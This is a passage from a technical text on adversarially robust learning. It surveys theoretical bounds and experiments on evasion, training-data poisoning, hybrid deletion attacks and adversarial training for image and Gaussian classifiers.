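Learning is harder under error-region risk, which compares the classifier's answer with the correct label of the altered input. Gourdeau and colleagues consider inputs made of bits and two possible rules, one that outputs the first bit and one that outputs the second. The two bits are always equal in the clean distribution, so a learner can't tell from any amount of data which rule is right, but this doesn't matter for ordinary classification.

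If an adversary flips either of the two bits, the rules disagree on the altered input, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong under one of them. Its risk is therefore at least 1/2 under at least one of the rules, even with unlimited data. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this result to every nontrivial class of rules. A class is trivial if it contains only one rule, or only two rules that disagree on every input. For any other class, a learner whose sample size grows only polynomially with the number of bits fails on some distribution against an adversary who flips one bit.

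A perfect classifier has no error-region risk, so this failure comes entirely from learning. Under corrupted-instance risk, even the true rule would fail here.

The proof lets the adversary's side choose an unnatural distribution, but some of the difficulty remains even when the distribution is natural. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) studies rules that classify an input as positive only if certain bits are all 1, on uniformly random inputs. If the adversary can flip b bits, the learner needs at least on the order of 2^b examples, which is about a thousand for b = 10 and a million for b = 20. If b grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of input bits, a polynomial number of examples is enough.

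*Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) proves a similar bound for Gaussian inputs and linear classifiers. If the adversary can move inputs by a small share κ of their typical length, the learner needs a number of examples exponential in κ² times the dimension. A learner with m examples cannot be sure of reducing its ordinary error below the order of 1/m, and the proof applies the concentration theorem from the section on epsilon-balls to that error.

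Diochnos and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on corrupted-instance risk, including work by Omar Montasser and colleagues (2019). That work is more favourable to the learner, but it aims only to get close to the best robust classifier in a class, which may itself have a high risk. The positive and negative results in learning theory do not conflict, because they use different definitions of risk and different standards for the learner.

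### Adversarial training on altered training data

Some protection does carry over from evasion to poisoning. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, consider an adversary who moves every training input by at most ε and leaves the labels correct. They prove that, for every classifier,

ordinary risk on clean data ≤ adversarial risk at radius ε on the altered data

Each clean input lies within ε of its altered version, so a classifier that is correct everywhere in the ε-ball around the altered version is also correct on the clean input. The error rate on clean data is therefore at most the fraction of altered inputs with an error somewhere in their ball. Adversarial training on the altered data lowers that fraction and so limits the error on clean data.

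They also analyse a Gaussian model of such an attack. Suppose each input has one strong number, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 40,000 weak numbers, which average +0.01 and −0.01. All have a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier uses all of them and is right on 98.7% of inputs. An adversary who can shift each number by up to ε = 0.02 can make the weak numbers in the training data average −0.01 in the first class and +0.01 in the second. A learner who trains on these data without any defence counts the weak numbers in the wrong direction and is right on only 9% of clean inputs. Adversarial training at radius 0.02 leads to a linear classifier that ignores the weak numbers and is right on 84% of clean inputs.

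Tao and colleagues found the same pattern when they altered every CIFAR-10 training image within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and trained a ResNet-18 network on the altered images. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent on unaltered test images.

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 94.3 | 85.2 |
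| Each image moved towards a wrong class | 15.7 | 17.3 | 84.2 |
| Each image moved towards its own class | 61.4 | 63.4 | 86.7 |
| One adversarial pattern added to all images of a class | 9.4 | 10.5 | 86.4 |
| One random pattern added to all images of a class | 10.1 | 27.6 | 84.6 |

The random pattern is the simplest attack and one of the most damaging. The network learns to recognise the pattern instead of the objects, and since test images contain no pattern, its accuracy is no better than guessing among ten classes. Training with random noise helps little, which was also true against evasion attacks. Adversarial training is nearly as accurate on the corrupted data as on clean data, but on clean data it is 9 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training.

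The theorem requires the defender's radius to be at least as large as the attacker's, but a smaller one may work in practice. When Tao and colleagues varied the defender's ℓ2 radius, the best value was between about 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the attack, although they usually gave the attacker a radius of 0.5.

### One definition for both stages

*Understanding Simultaneous Train and Test Robustness* (Awasthi, Balakrishnan and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) covers both attacks in one definition. The training data come from a distribution within distance s of the clean distribution, and the test inputs come from one within distance t of the clean distribution. The learner's risk is its classifier's largest error over all permitted test distributions. A learner is train-and-test robust if this risk is at most a constant times the risk of the best classifier in its class, plus a small sampling error.

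With unlimited data, a learner can achieve a guarantee of this kind by preparing for a larger attack. It picks the classifier with the smallest worst-case error over all distributions within s + t of the training distribution. Let r(u) be the lowest worst-case error that any classifier in the class achieves when the test distribution may lie up to u from the clean one. The learner's risk is then at most

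r(2s + t)

This holds because every permitted test distribution lies within s + t of the training distribution, so the learner has prepared for it. Every distribution the learner prepared for lies within 2s + t of the clean one. The best classifier for radius 2s + t therefore has an error of at most r(2s + t) on all of them, and the worst-case error of the learner's choice over these distributions is no higher.

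For the Gaussian classes with means −1 and 1, if both W∞ budgets are 0.2, the guarantee is r(0.6) = Φ(−0.4) = 0.345, compared with r(0.2) = 0.212 for a learner with clean data. The actual increase in risk can be much smaller. If the adversary shifts all training readings up by 0.2, the learner puts its threshold at 0.2 instead of 0, and its risk is 0.216.

The argument works for any distance if both stages use the same one. In total variation, a test adversary with budget t can raise any classifier's error by t, up to a maximum of 1, by replacing some inputs with ones that the classifier gets wrong. This doesn't change which classifier is best, so preparing for the adversary amounts to ordinary empirical risk minimisation. When s = η, t = 0 and the class contains a perfect classifier, the guarantee is r(2η) = 2η, the same as under nasty noise.

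The two stages can also use different distances, but then the learner needs a defence against each. Awasthi and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers on Gaussian inputs when the adversary moves training and test inputs slightly and replaces some of the training data. The algorithm restricts the total size of the weights, which limits how much small moves can change the classifier's output, and reweights the examples to control their variance, much as filtering does.

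If the class contains a perfect classifier and nobody attacks the test inputs, the best possible risk is 0. Their definition allows only a constant multiple of that risk, so it requires a risk of 0, which no learner can guarantee from corrupted data. They therefore also propose a weaker definition, which compares the learner with the best that anyone could guarantee knowing only the corrupted distribution. Robustness under the original definition implies robustness under the weaker one, and the reverse holds if the learner is compared with a benchmark for a slightly larger radius.

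### Why protecting the training data is not enough

Awasthi and colleagues do not expect the converse, that robustness to corrupted training data implies robustness at test time, and Tao's Gaussian model provides a counterexample. In that model, a training method that always finds the best classifier for clean inputs, however the training data is corrupted, would select one that uses all 40,001 numbers. This classifier's score for an input averages 5 in the direction of the correct class, with a standard deviation of 2.2. An adversary who can change each number by 0.02 at test time can shift the score by 8, which leaves the classifier right on only about 9% of inputs. A classifier that uses only the strong number is right on 84% under the same attack, but a method that minimizes error on clean inputs would not select it.

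Robustness within an epsilon-ball does not protect against replaced training examples either, as the rod labelled "short" at 1,000 millimetres showed. Even a learner that avoids this kind of mistake cannot guarantee an error below the lower bounds for malicious and nasty noise. If the factory's models differed so much that no small perturbation could turn one into another, a classifier with zero adversarial risk would exist, but flipped labels on model A would still prevent any learner from guaranteeing an error below 10%.

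### Deleting a few examples first

Defences that work against each attack alone may also fail when an adversary combines the two. Diochnos and colleagues study hybrid attacks, in which an adversary first deletes a small share of the training data and then perturbs the test inputs. They use error-region risk and assume a concentrated distribution, such as a high-dimensional Gaussian.

Suppose each input consists of 10,000 independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1, and two linear rules disagree on 1% of inputs. If an adversary deletes every training example on which the rules disagree, the learner cannot tell which rule is correct, and whichever classifier it picks will be wrong on at least 0.5% of inputs under one of the two rules. By the concentration theorem, an adversary who can move each input by a distance of 4.9 can raise this error to 99%. That distance is about 5% of the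 length of a typical input, which is 100.

Deleting the examples alone would do little harm, since either rule the learner picked would be wrong on at most 1% of inputs. With clean data, the learner could weaken the test-time attack by collecting more examples, which would shrink the error region. Deletion prevents this, because the missing region stays the same size however large the sample is. Diochnos and colleagues conclude that some classes that are learnable without such attacks are impossible to learn under them. This holds even if the deleted share shrinks as the dimension grows, as long as it shrinks at no more than a polynomial rate.

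This result is compatible with that of Awasthi and colleagues. Their guarantee is relative to the best worst-case error at a larger radius, which may be high, and it requires the same distance at both stages. Diochnos and colleagues let the adversary contaminate a limited amount of the training data and move test inputs a limited distance, and they judge altered inputs by their new labels. They leave open whether a similar impossibility holds for corrupted-instance risk, which nearly all experiments measure.

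All six attacks that Tao and colleagues tested make small changes and keep the labels correct, so the results do not show how adversarial training performs when an attacker replaces examples. For one data set, photographs of house numbers, they measured accuracy on both unaltered and attacked test images. Both accuracies improved as they added clean examples to the altered training set, but accuracy under attack varied with the training attack used, and Tao and colleagues call for further study of this.

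They also cite experiments in which adversarial training made backdoor attacks worse. In a backdoor attack, the adversary puts a small mark on some training images so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the mark appears. The theorem does not rule out this result, because it bounds the error on clean inputs when every training image has moved by at most ε and kept its correct label. A backdoor attack can involve a mark that changes an image by more than ε, a false label, and test images that also carry the mark.
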